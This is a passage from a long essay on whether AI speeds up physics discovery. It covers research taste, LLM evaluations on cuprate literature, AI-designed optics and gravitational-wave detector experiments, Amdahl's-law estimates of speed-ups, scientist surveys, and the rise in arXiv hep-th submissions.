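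A good student can solve for u and expand the fraction in an afternoon, and any of the stronger agents could do it in minutes. Wilson and Fisher needed judgement before the algebra, to see that four dimensions was the right place to start although no magnet is four-dimensional, and after it, to trust the result at ε = 1, where the argument that justified it no longer holds.

### How much foresight did the guesses need?

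These examples are strong evidence that some discoveries depended on choosing which calculation to do, but weaker evidence about what an AI system would need, because physicists remember the guesses that worked. Nobody has counted the wavefunctions that other theorists proposed and dropped.

A system that can calculate quickly might also replace some foresight with trial and error. In quantum mechanics, no guessed wavefunction gives an energy below the true minimum, so a program could rank thousands of guesses by their energy and check the best ones against exact solutions for a handful of electrons. Laughlin's formula would have done very well in such a search. Physicists could have checked the Wilson–Fisher result too, since they had good numerical estimates of the exponent by 1972. However, a search covers only the variations that somebody has included, and few people would have included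 the number of dimensions.

It's easier to test whether a model notices that a simplification has failed. Smidt writes that knowing which details to ignore is often as important as knowing which to keep, and some exam questions test this. In one question that Ansari and colleagues examined, a projectile explodes in flight. GPT-5.6 Sol applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they land. The rule holds at any one moment, but the fragments can land at different times. In another question, about whether a material superconducts, the model worked out the exceptional case in which electrons can't move between sites, but didn't account for it in its answer. It made each mistake in all four attempts. Such mistakes are now uncommon on problems with definite answers, but in open research there is no answer key to reveal them.

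### Judging ideas before and after the work

An experiment in computing research compared AI's ideas with human experts' ideas. Reviewers who read only the proposals rated the AI's ideas more novel, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the experts', spending roughly 100 hours on each. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

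The AI's advantage in novelty disappeared. When each idea's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the differences between the human and AI ideas is significant. The human ideas were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality when every review was counted separately, but the four or five reviews of each project aren't independent. An experiment with 43 ideas can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate human advantage.

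The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned language models rather than physics, so the scores can't be carried over. The change in the ratings is more useful because it shows that even experts rated the ideas differently once they had results. Before that, they had to imagine how the work would turn out. The physicists' observations should be treated with caution for the same reason, since a proposal that looks dull to a theorist might have looked better after someone had done the calculation.

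Repeating the experiment in theoretical physics would now be much cheaper. An agent that solves a typical TheoPhysEval problem for under three dollars could carry out hundreds of ideas, both its own and physicists', for less than one 100-hour project costs. Physicists could then judge the results blind.

### Reading a disputed literature

Physicists also need judgement to tell which results in their field matter. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement on cuprates, ceramics containing copper and oxygen that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered these superconductors in 1986 and still disagree about how they work.

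Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions that require deep knowledge of the experiments. The group also collected 3,279 papers, mostly from the references of 15 review articles, and picked out the 1,726 that reported experiments. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 answered the questions using web search, while Google's NotebookLM and a system the group built used the collected papers. Nine of the specialists then graded the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written them.

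NotebookLM did best on completeness, balance and supporting evidence. The abstract credits both systems that used the collection, but the custom one did not score detectably higher on completeness than any of the four that searched the web (p = 0.14 to 0.62). So access to good papers alone doesn't seem to be enough.

One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a "quantum critical point", a sudden change in the state of the material at absolute zero. The experts listed ten kinds of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. Some of the missing papers were in the collection but didn't use the phrase "quantum critical point", so the systems didn't connect them with the question. In another case, NotebookLM presented an early claim about how electrons pair up without making clear that later papers, also in the collection, had overturned it. The experts found that the systems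 couldn't separate central theories from peripheral ones, or speculation from consensus.

A physicist who couldn't do this would choose poor problems, so the study bears on taste, but only indirectly, because the systems didn't have to choose a question. The blind grading also included no human answers for comparison. The study's greatest weakness is its age. Guo and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, but they collected the answers in December 2024 and describe the evaluation as out of date. By the time they wrote it up, several of the experts had noticed that newer models handled text better, but the group's impression was that models still couldn't find the right graphs in papers. The study is good evidence of how models read physics in late 2024, but it can't establish what Astra or Opus 5.5 can do.

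### Whether a model can learn taste

Matthew Schwartz thinks this human advantage is temporary. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March, he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) quotes one of his slides: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." As evidence, he said that the number of adjustable parameters in the models grows about tenfold each year. He also suggested that people may be unable to understand a final theory of physics, much as cats will never understand chess.

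Parameters are a poor measure of intelligence, since newer models often beat much larger older ones, and a hundred thousand times as many parameters would not mean a hundred thousand times the ability. Models needed less correction in physics projects as 2026 went on, which is better evidence for his forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Brown (2026) made a similar extrapolation, from models at the level of a preschooler to models beyond a graduate student in about five years. But both trends mostly concern problem-solving, and those who make the argument from taste already accept that AI will excel at it.

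Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed with Schwartz at the same session. He said that asking questions is the essence of physics and "at least so far, 100% our domain". He argued that models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists are at their best when they depart from it. Yet Chua reports that both men think AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade, so they disagree mainly about what physicists can still offer until then.

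Whether this learning succeeded would depend on the feedback. AlphaZero taught itself in nine hours to play chess better than any person, though players once thought a feel for positions took a lifetime to acquire. But every chess game ends in a result, while a physicist can finish a calculation without learning whether it was worth doing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that *The Ideation-Execution Gap* suggests using the outcomes of executed ideas to search for better ones. That works well if the outcome is a benchmark score. In theoretical physics, the most obvious substitute is to have physicists rate the results. Chandra and colleagues say physicists share a rough understanding of what is interesting, so a model could probably learn it. But Ginsberg worries that a model trained to please the average physicist might reject an idea as odd as 3.99 dimensions.

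There may be a way around this, because it is easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. Before 1972, few theorists would have backed the idea of changing the number of dimensions. Its value was much plainer once they could see that two lines of algebra moved the exponent from 0.5 to 0.583. A system with only moderate taste might therefore do well by trying many strange ideas and showing physicists the few whose results look promising. This requires much less of a model than Laughlin's foresight, but nobody has shown that it works for important questions in physics, and Schwartz's experience with the uninteresting connections suggests that the selection is difficult.

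### What the defences of human physics defend

Several recent essays argue that people will remain important in science. In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, Georgescu (2026) argues that free play, deep craft, social interaction and the search for questions make a physicist, and that these are hard to automate because they depend on experience, community and time. People may need all three to acquire these qualities, but it doesn't follow that a machine would.

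*Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, avoids this problem because its argument doesn't depend on AI having limits. They compare science to the marathon, which people still run although a fast car can cover the distance in about 12 minutes. They argue that science aims at understanding as well as useful answers, and that people would still have to work to understand what a machine had found. This is a good reason for people to keep doing physics, but it isn't evidence that AI can't choose the questions.

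The more immediate difficulty is how students will develop judgement. They learn which simplifications are safe and which results are worth having partly by working through problems like those in TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues now advise against assigning such problems as original research, because an agent can produce the answer, and suggest using them only if everyone understands that the purpose is practice. If students skip the practice, the next generation of physicists may have less of the judgement that current agents seem to lack.

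## Testing a theory against nature

Good judgement helps a physicist pick theories worth working on, but an elegant, correctly worked-out theory can still be false. Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, said in Chang's article that an entirely consistent theory may still not be the one that describes nature, so it has to be tested against nature. She was not attacking AI, and in October her institute announced an initiative to speed up physics research with it.

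The argument depends on two premises. The first is that more than one consistent theory fits everything physicists have measured so far. The second is that those theories disagree about something nobody has measured yet. If both are true, reasoning from the known facts cannot identify the right theory, and somebody has to make an observation.

The first premise could fail if only one theory of quantum gravity is consistent, as some theorists have hoped. Pure thought might then find that theory. But a proof that no other theory is possible would still need starting assumptions, such as that quantum mechanics holds at every energy, and physicists believe such assumptions only because of measurements.

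The conclusion is only that neither people nor AI systems can settle the question by thought alone. An AI system could still propose the right theory, design the experiment that confirms it and analyse the data. It might propose the theory years in advance, but nobody could know the theory was right until the measurement was made.

### The simplest unified theory

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and hypercharge forces are parts of a single force. Their theory is known as SU(5), after its mathematical symmetry. It sorts the 15 left-handed members of a family of matter particles into a group of five and a group of ten. The group of five contains the electron, the neutrino and three versions of the down antiquark, and the symmetry requires their electric charges to add up to zero. If q is the antiquark's charge, then

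3q − 1 + 0 = 0, so q = 1/3

That is the correct value, and it helps explain why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. The theory was consistent and fitted the measurements of the time.

It also made a startling prediction. Because quarks and electrons belong to the same groups, the theory contains very heavy particles, called X, that can turn one into the other. A proton can then decay, for instance into a positron and a pion. Roughly, and in units that physicists use to simplify such formulas,

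proton lifetime ≈ M⁴ / (α²m⁵)

where M is the mass of the X particle, m the mass of the proton and α the strength of the unified force. Theorists estimated M by calculating how the strengths of the three known forces change with energy and where they would meet. Taking M as 4 × 10¹⁴ GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV) and α as 1/41 gives a lifetime of about 10³⁰ years. The fourth power makes the estimate uncertain, since doubling M makes the lifetime 16 times longer. By the early 1980s, estimates for the decay into a positron and a pion centred on 4.5 × 10²⁹ years and reached up to about 2 × 10³¹.

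The universe is only 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, but physicists can test for much longer proton lifetimes by watching many protons at once. The IMB detector, in a salt mine near Cleveland, Ohio, monitored 3,300 tonnes of water, containing about 10³³ protons, for the flashes of light that a decay would cause. At the central estimate of the proton's lifetime, more than 500 of these protons should have decayed in the first 80 days, and at the upper end about ten should have. The physicists found no such decays, although the detector should have picked up most of them.

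| Year | Detector | Shortest lifetime still allowed for this decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | IMB | 6.5 × 10³¹ years |
| 1989 | Kamiokande | 2.6 × 10³² years |
| 1998 | Super-Kamiokande | 1.6 × 10³³ years |
| 2017 | Super-Kamiokande | 1.6 × 10³⁴ years |
| 2020 | Super-Kamiokande | 2.4 × 10³⁴ years |

The first limit was three times the upper end of the prediction, and the latest is more than 50,000 times the central estimate. Nobody had found a mistake in the mathematics, and a formal proof that SU(5) makes protons decay would be as valid today as in 1974. But the detectors ruled out only the simplest version. Theorists have since developed more elaborate unified theories in which protons live longer, and experimenters are still looking for the decay.

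### Energies that no collider can reach

Some theories may never face a test like this. The quantum effects of gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, which one gets by combining the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. It is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. The LHC collides protons at 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV, so the ratio is

1.2 × 10¹⁹ / 13,600 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴

or nearly 10¹⁵. With magnets of the same strength, a collider's ring has to grow in proportion to its energy. The LHC's ring is 27 kilometres around, and one for the Planck energy would measure about 2,500 light years. An idea about quantum gravity, such as those in the preprint written with Astra's help, could therefore be right and stay unconfirmed for as long as anyone does physics. Smidt makes the general point that what people can build limits the questions physics can ask, long before any measurement.

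SU(5) is also a good counterexample to this pessimism. Its X particle was about 30 billion times too heavy for the LHC to produce, yet a tank of water was enough to test the theory. Heavy particles can have very rare effects at low energies, and a long enough observation can detect them without a more powerful collider. But this method has limits. If a particle at the Planck energy made protons decay in the same way, their lifetime would be about 10⁴⁸ years, and there would be roughly one decay every two years in all the Earth's oceans combined.

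Long distances can also make tiny effects measurable. In some proposals about quantum gravity, higher-energy light travels slightly slower, by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of about 31 GeV from an explosion whose light had travelled for seven billion years. Allowing for the expansion of the universe, the delay should have been about one second. The photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the explosion began, just early enough to rule out the simplest proposals.

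Testing a theory doesn't always require new data. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for over 50 years when Einstein derived it from general relativity, without adjusting anything. Physicists have comparable puzzles today, including dark matter, the masses of neutrinos and the near absence of antimatter in the universe. An AI system could work on these using existing measurements.

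But existing data can also support a wrong idea. Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune from oddities in Uranus's orbit, explained those in Mercury's with an unseen planet, which others named Vulcan. It could account for the same 43 arcseconds, and astronomers searched for it for decades. An old measurement is most convincing when the theory can't be adjusted to fit it, which is harder to judge when an AI model can try thousands of adjustments.

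### An experiment that a program designed

Carena's argument still leaves AI plenty of experimental work, some of which is older than Astra. In September 2026, the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* announced a paper in *Nature* on experiments that AI had designed. The announcement presents the paper as an account of the current state of the approach, and Adrien (2026), in *L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, describes it as a review of earlier work. The paper therefore doesn't report a new measurement, and whether the experiments were built depends on the individual project.

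Adrien explains that engineers have long used computers to find the best settings for an apparatus whose layout they had already chosen, but the newer programs also select the components and how to connect them. People still choose the scientific question, the practical limits and the way to score a design. Most of these programs search through simulated layouts and keep the ones that score well; they aren't language models like Astra.

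Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, began this work as a student in Vienna. His group had spent weeks trying to produce a complicated form of entanglement with the equipment it had. In March 2014 he wrote a program in a few hours that combined the components at random, left it running, and found a solution the next morning. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program stored useful combinations and reused them as building blocks. One of its designs did not use the photon sources as Krenn had expected. Working out why led him and his colleagues to a new concept, "entanglement by path identity", and to a link between such experiments and the mathematics of graphs.

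The best-tested result of this approach came from a later program, PyTheus. Physicists had a standard way to entangle two photons that have never met. They take two entangled pairs and make a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. PyTheus found a layout that needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. It uses four sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons:

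| Source | Where its two photons go | Polarization of the photon on path 1 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paths 1 and 3 | Vertical |
| B | Paths 2 and 4 | Vertical |
| C | Paths 1 and 2 | Horizontal |
| D | Paths 3 and 4 | Horizontal |

Suppose two sources fire and one photon arrives on each path. The sources must have been either A and B or C and D, because any other two would send two photons to the same path. In the first case the photons on paths 1 and 4 are both vertical, and in the second they are both horizontal. Nothing in the apparatus records which case occurred, so in quantum theory the two possibilities combine, and the photons on paths 1 and 4 are entangled even though no source sends a pair to those two paths.

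Krenn was convinced the design must be wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, until his team analysed it mathematically. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, then built it in Nanjing. They measured how strongly the polarizations of the two photons agree at four combinations of detector angles, and added up the sizes of the results:

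0.549 + 0.612 + 0.653 + 0.459 = 2.27

If each photon carried its own predetermined measurement results, this sum could not exceed 2. Quantum theory allows up to 2.83. The measured value, with an uncertainty of 0.08, lies more than three standard errors above 2. The photons' state also matched the intended one to 87%. In a second version, the group ignored the photon on path 3 altogether. The match fell to 61%, but any match above 50% demonstrates entanglement.

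The four "sources", however, were beams from one laser passing through one crystal, so the photons were less independent than the title suggests. Krenn was also one of the paper's authors, which makes it less of an outside confirmation than Quanta Magazine's account implies. Still, researchers built the experiment and it worked. By the definition used for starlight, this is a confirmed discovery, because it established a new way to entangle particles. It did not require a new law of nature, since ordinary quantum theory predicts the effect. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the idea to more photons and more complicated states, but only in theory.

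Krenn's group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports that experimenters have built numerous other designs from his programs.

### Gravitational-wave detectors on a computer

No one has built the most ambitious designs. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their lengths. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program to look for better layouts. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways.

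To get around this number, the team's program started from a large grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to several hundred adjustable settings. A mirror set to let all light through has no effect, so the program could change the layout by changing the settings. It improved thousands of starting points in a simulator and removed parts that made no difference. This took about 1.5 million processor hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

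About 50 designs beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, even after the team tuned Voyager's settings for the same signals. The best design for detecting exploding stars was 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager on average. It could detect them 1.6 times as far away, which is about four times the volume of space, and so should detect about four times as many. For the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, a 4.1-fold improvement would mean detecting nearly 70 times as many events.

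These gains exist only in simulation, which is a useful check, but a program can exploit whatever the simulator leaves out. Krenn and colleagues report that when they scored designs at too few frequencies, the program put very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. After simplifying some of the best designs, they found that random heat motion in the mirrors would cause unacceptable noise, and they had to optimise the designs again with longer distances between mirrors. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full advantage.

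Rana Adhikari, one of the three authors, estimated a much smaller gain for the existing observatory. He told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if the program's ideas had been available when it was built. It could then have surveyed a third to a half more volume of space. The improvement came from an extra three-kilometre ring for the light, which the team needed months to understand. The ring probably relies on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

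Krenn and colleagues think the method should work wherever there are a great many possible designs, a fast and reliable simulator and a definite score. The score is hard to define when the aim is to find something unexpected. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would most like to discover an astrophysical object nobody has imagined. Nobody can simulate the signal from such an object, so the best a program can do is make the detector sensitive to as wide a range of signals as possible.

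### AI at the controls

In October, The News International wrote that AI was already running lab experiments. In a limited sense, it had been doing so for ten years. In 2016 a group in Australia cooled a gas to about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero and let a learning program control three laser beams. IFLScience reported that within an hour the program had learned to cool the gas to about a billionth of a degree, using methods the physicists would not have guessed, such as turning one laser up and down and compensating with another. The program controlled real equipment, and the result of every attempt was measured. But physicists had first produced the resulting state of matter in 1995, and the program's task was to produce it faster.

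Tuning large machines is a similar job. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (2026) reports that AI adjusts the controls of Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago that looks for muons turning into electrons. The article gives no measurements of how much the AI helps.

Researchers now use language models as well as these specialised programs. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten requirements for agents that work with experimenters and reports six case studies of its approach, including designing devices, controlling hardware and analysing data. The system's builders ran these demonstrations themselves, so the results are better evidence that such work is possible than of how often it succeeds. Reed and colleagues also had to add instructions and software to ordinary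 language models, which suggests that an agent like Astra in Codex isn't ready to run a laboratory without such additions.

| Work | Did anyone build it? | What did they measure? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTheus's four-source design | Yes, in Nanjing | Entanglement between photons that never met |
| Its extension to more photons | No | Nothing yet |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | No | Simulated sensitivity only |
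| Ultracold gas | The apparatus already existed | The gas cooled as intended |
| Mu2e | The apparatus already existed | HotHardware gives no figures |

The more independent examples come from other sciences. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) reports on a system that designs and runs its own experiments, but in medical research. Adam, an earlier robot scientist, chose which growth experiments to do, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people had already defined the available actions and measurements. Inventing an experiment is harder, because the system must first work out where two theories differ observably, and may then need a kind of apparatus that doesn't exist. In the starlight example, a system like Adam could choose the exposure time of the photographs, but inventing the experiment requires realising that an eclipse makes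 the measurement possible.

*When AI meets quantum information* (2026) describes "self-driving" quantum laboratories, in which AI would connect the design, manufacture, control and testing of a device in one loop. This suits quantum hardware because a chip, unlike a four-kilometre detector or an eclipse, can be made and tested repeatedly.

### A correct prediction that nobody understands

Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what would happen if AI one day gave physicists a prediction that experiments confirmed but nobody could explain. A small case already exists. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter from the properties of nearby clumps. It fits better than the formula people had devised. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it describes the data very well but is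 "lacking the story about how you get there". The group found the formula in a simulation of the universe, so it has not yet been confirmed for real dark matter.

Physicists have accepted unexplained formulas before. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found one for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength = 364.56 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the four visible hydrogen lines he knew. With n = 7 it gives 397 nanometres, and he then learned that astronomers had already measured a line there. It is reasonable to count the formula as a discovery even though nobody could explain it until 28 years later, when Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in 1913.

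A less fortunate formula dates from the eighteenth century. The Titius–Bode rule gives the planets' distances from the Sun, as multiples of the Earth's distance:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The Titius-Bode rule predicted that the next planet beyond Saturn would be 19.6 astronomical units from the Sun, and in 1781 William Herschel found Uranus at 19.2. It also predicted an object at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres there. These two successes made the rule look like a law of nature. But it predicted 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1, and most astronomers now regard the rule as little more than a coincidence.

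In 1890 the two formulas alone gave no reason to trust one more than the other, except that Balmer's was far more accurate. A confirmed prediction without an explanation can therefore count as a discovery, but only of a regularity within the tested range. With an explanation, physicists can work out how far beyond that range the regularity should hold. For example, astronomers had attributed some lines in starlight to hydrogen. Bohr's model showed that these lines came from helium that had lost an electron, and experiments then confirmed this.

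*A new kind of science* (2026) asks whether AI is turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations. Max Planck Research (2024) raises the possibility that AI could understand complex systems better than people do, and asks whether an AI that could also explain them would count as an equal. If an AI system couldn't explain them, physicists would still have to do the work of understanding that Kempes and Krakauer describe, but they would have little reason to reject its correct predictions.

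The missing explanation also matters more for some kinds of AI output than for others. Krenn's puzzling designs obey known laws, so physicists can simulate and build them to find out whether they work before anyone understands why. A formula for dark matter isn't backed by known laws, so only new observations can show where it fails.

Krenn's group is also trying to make the designs easier to understand. Researchers used to need days or weeks to understand one, if they ever did, according to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026). In the group's newer system, a language model writes a short program that generates a family of experiments, for example for four, six or eight photons, and a person can read the general rule in the code. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that the system found some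 previously unknown constructions, but it sometimes misses the intended quantum state or finds no solution.

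## Whether faster calculation speeds up discovery

A computer program found the extra ring of light that could improve LIGO, but Adhikari's team then spent months working out why it helped. AI greatly speeds up some steps of research, but the steps it hardly speeds up largely determine the overall pace.

Suppose a project in theoretical physics takes 100 weeks, 40 of them for calculation. The 40% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not a measured figure. If an agent calculates 100 times faster, the 40 weeks shrink to 0.4 and the other 60 stay as they were:

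speed-up = 100 / (60 + 0.4) = 1.66

A further hundredfold improvement would raise this only to 1.67. Computer engineers call the principle Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to machines with many processors. If someone had to spend ten weeks checking the agent's work, the gain would fall to 1.42.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Calculation's share of the project | Speed-up if calculation is 100 times faster |
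|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.66 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 17 |

Theorists belong in different rows of this table. Daniel Harlow, whom Ren quotes, says that in quantum gravity he may have done 95% of the work by the time he can start calculating, which puts him in the first row. Doctoral students are much further down. In *The short age of dragon riders*, Tilloy (2026) writes that since about August public models have been better than most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks, including most of what students did day to day.

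Calculation can account for almost none of the time it takes to confirm a discovery. Astronomers tested general relativity during an eclipse three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory, and faster calculation would not have made the eclipse happen sooner.

Amdahl's law is limited as a forecast because it assumes that the other steps stay the same. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI shortens several of them at once. Halving the other 60 weeks in the example would double the speed-up to 3.3. The paper also argues that AI can help choose the next experiment where experiments limit the speed of discovery. If one experiment in ten finds something new and better choices raise that to one in five, discoveries come twice as often, even though no experiment runs any faster.

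The law also compares two ways of doing the same project, so there is no meaningful speed-up for a project that nobody would have started without AI. Juan Maldacena, a leading theoretical physicist, told Kagan-Kans that physicists increasingly find AI helpful with "calculations that in the past were maybe too long".

### How much time scientists save

AI can make individual tasks much faster. Abhijit Chakraborty, who works on quantum simulations at Virginia Tech, said in *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (APS News, 2026) that a coding task that used to take four or five hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes, which is 16 to 30 times faster.

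Matthew Schwartz's paper on the C-parameter is a rare case with an estimate of how much time AI saved on a whole project. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the project took two weeks and more than 50 hours of his supervision, and would have taken him three to five months without AI. (He has mentioned a year elsewhere, which is presumably how long a student would take.) By this estimate, AI made the project roughly six to eleven times faster, which is only possible if it sped up at least five sixths of the work. But Schwartz picked a problem he knew he could solve, the estimate of the time without AI is his own, and the comparison covers only the time to produce a paper, not the time to make a measurement.

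Average speedups are far lower. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which in a 40-hour week means working about 1.2 times as fast. They put most of the saved time back into research, but they lost some of the gains to checking AI's work (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026).

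Gamble reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that nearly half of the scientists surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to experiments and validation. The backlog alone doesn't show that discovery has stalled, because scientists may be testing more ideas than before while producing new ones even faster. But it suggests that many scientists could not use more ideas. The survey covers all of science, however, and a theorist's backlog may consist of calculations, which AI would speed up.

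Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) provides data for checking the assumed 40%. The company classified about 207,000 research sessions and compared them with estimates of how researchers spend their time. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that data analysis takes 27.6% of research time across the sciences and gathering data takes 28.6%. Making data analysis, the category closest to calculation, 100 times faster would speed up the average project 1.38 times. Scientists use Claude much less for gathering data than for analyzing it.

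These shares leave out teaching, refereeing and other duties, which take up an estimated 63% of researchers' working time. If AI halved the time those duties take and researchers spent all the freed hours on research, they would have almost 1.9 times as much time for it, a larger gain than the factor of 1.66 from near-instant calculation. The estimates are rough because they come from a data set that a language model helped build.

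Anthropic also modelled how much research output could grow. In its scenarios for statistics and computer science, output rises to about twice the present level with current AI, and to 15 to 16 times the present level if AI does every step that isn't physical. Anthropic says these scenarios follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts. By the simple arithmetic above, a ceiling of 16 times means about 6% of the work can't be automated. The ceiling would be much lower for an experimental physicist who has to build a detector and wait for data.

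*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of scientists in an OpenAI survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But as EconoTimes points out in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents were thinking about an imaginary discovery ten years away. Their answers show what they hope for and don't show whether AI speeds up discovery.

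### Agents around the clock

Some theorists now organise their days around AI agents. Andreas Karch told Kagan-Kans that his agents run "pretty much" 24 hours a day, partly to check his old papers. Schwartz counted 20 open sessions during an interview in October. According to 果壳, each used 10 to 20 agents on a different problem, which makes 200 to 400 agents in total.

Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Maldacena thanked OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. These acknowledgements show that some leading physicists use language models, but not how much the models contributed. But Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department and is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, had never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). She calls AI's help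 in tuning the Mu2e experiment "a godsend", but objects that language models learn from other people's writing without proper credit.

In the summer, several theorists described their experience with AI in comments on *HEP-TH and AI* (Woit, 2026), a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. Emil Martinec had avoided numerical work because learning to do it well took too long, and now did it with Claude. He had the model write a research plan, then revised the plan with its help and worked through it in stages. He joked that Claude made mistakes ten times faster than he could, but its speed also let him try many more directions. Chethan Krishnan wrote that he used to drop ideas that led too far from his specialty and now does so less often. A commenter called Zohar found AI very useful for numerics but advised against consulting it about conceptual confusion, saying that this nearly always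 wasted time.

These comments date from before Astra's release or shortly after it, and one of the theorists warned that any assessment would be out of date within weeks. But the comments fit the arithmetic well, because AI had sped up the technical steps without much reducing the time these physicists spent on deep questions.

Easy calculation has also made some physicists more secretive. Karch says that anyone who hears a good idea can set agents to work on it at once, so people with big ideas keep quieter about them. If that becomes common, physicists will have fewer of the conversations in which they find out early that an idea is wrong.

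### A third more papers

Physicists post most of their papers on the website arXiv before a journal accepts them. Its section for high-energy theory, hep-th, received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the section's annual growth had never exceeded 8%, according to 果壳.

Such counts are easy to get wrong. In February 2026, Woit reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* a jump from 780 papers in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025. Philip Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had Claude Code repeat the search and got nearly the same numbers, but noticed that the search sorted papers by their latest revision. This inflates the counts for recent months, because a paper from December 2024 that was revised the following March counts towards March, while the newest papers have had little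 time to be revised.

Woit later counted the papers again by original submission date. The increase was still about a third over three months, and it reached 49% in August. Since the average for the first ten months is 30%, growth must have been slower in other months. Von Hippel pointed in a comment to another analysis, in which the rise began between April and May. AI is the obvious explanation for such a sudden change, although Woit found few papers that openly relied on AI's results.

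More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Woit took a quick look at August's papers and saw no sign that they were better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". He had a low opinion of the field long before AI, so he isn't a neutral judge. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but their science is probably sound. Neither has tested his impression on a random sample.

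Even if every paper were good, physicists would have limited time to read them. With 30% more papers and the same reading time, the average paper gets 23% less attention. Scott Aaronson compares this to an endless buffet, where even the finest food is no use to someone who is full. The people who run arXiv are also under strain. CERN Courier reports that they are rejecting a larger share of papers, and that the number they hold back for review has risen even faster.

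A single difficult paper can occupy many experts. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity, written with Astra's help, has 54 pages of main text. According to Ren, physicists who went through it objected that he had postponed or assumed the hardest steps, such as a proof that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity. No program can settle the dispute, and agents can produce papers like this much faster than specialists can argue about them, so checking may become the slowest step in theory as well.

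### What students learned by calculating

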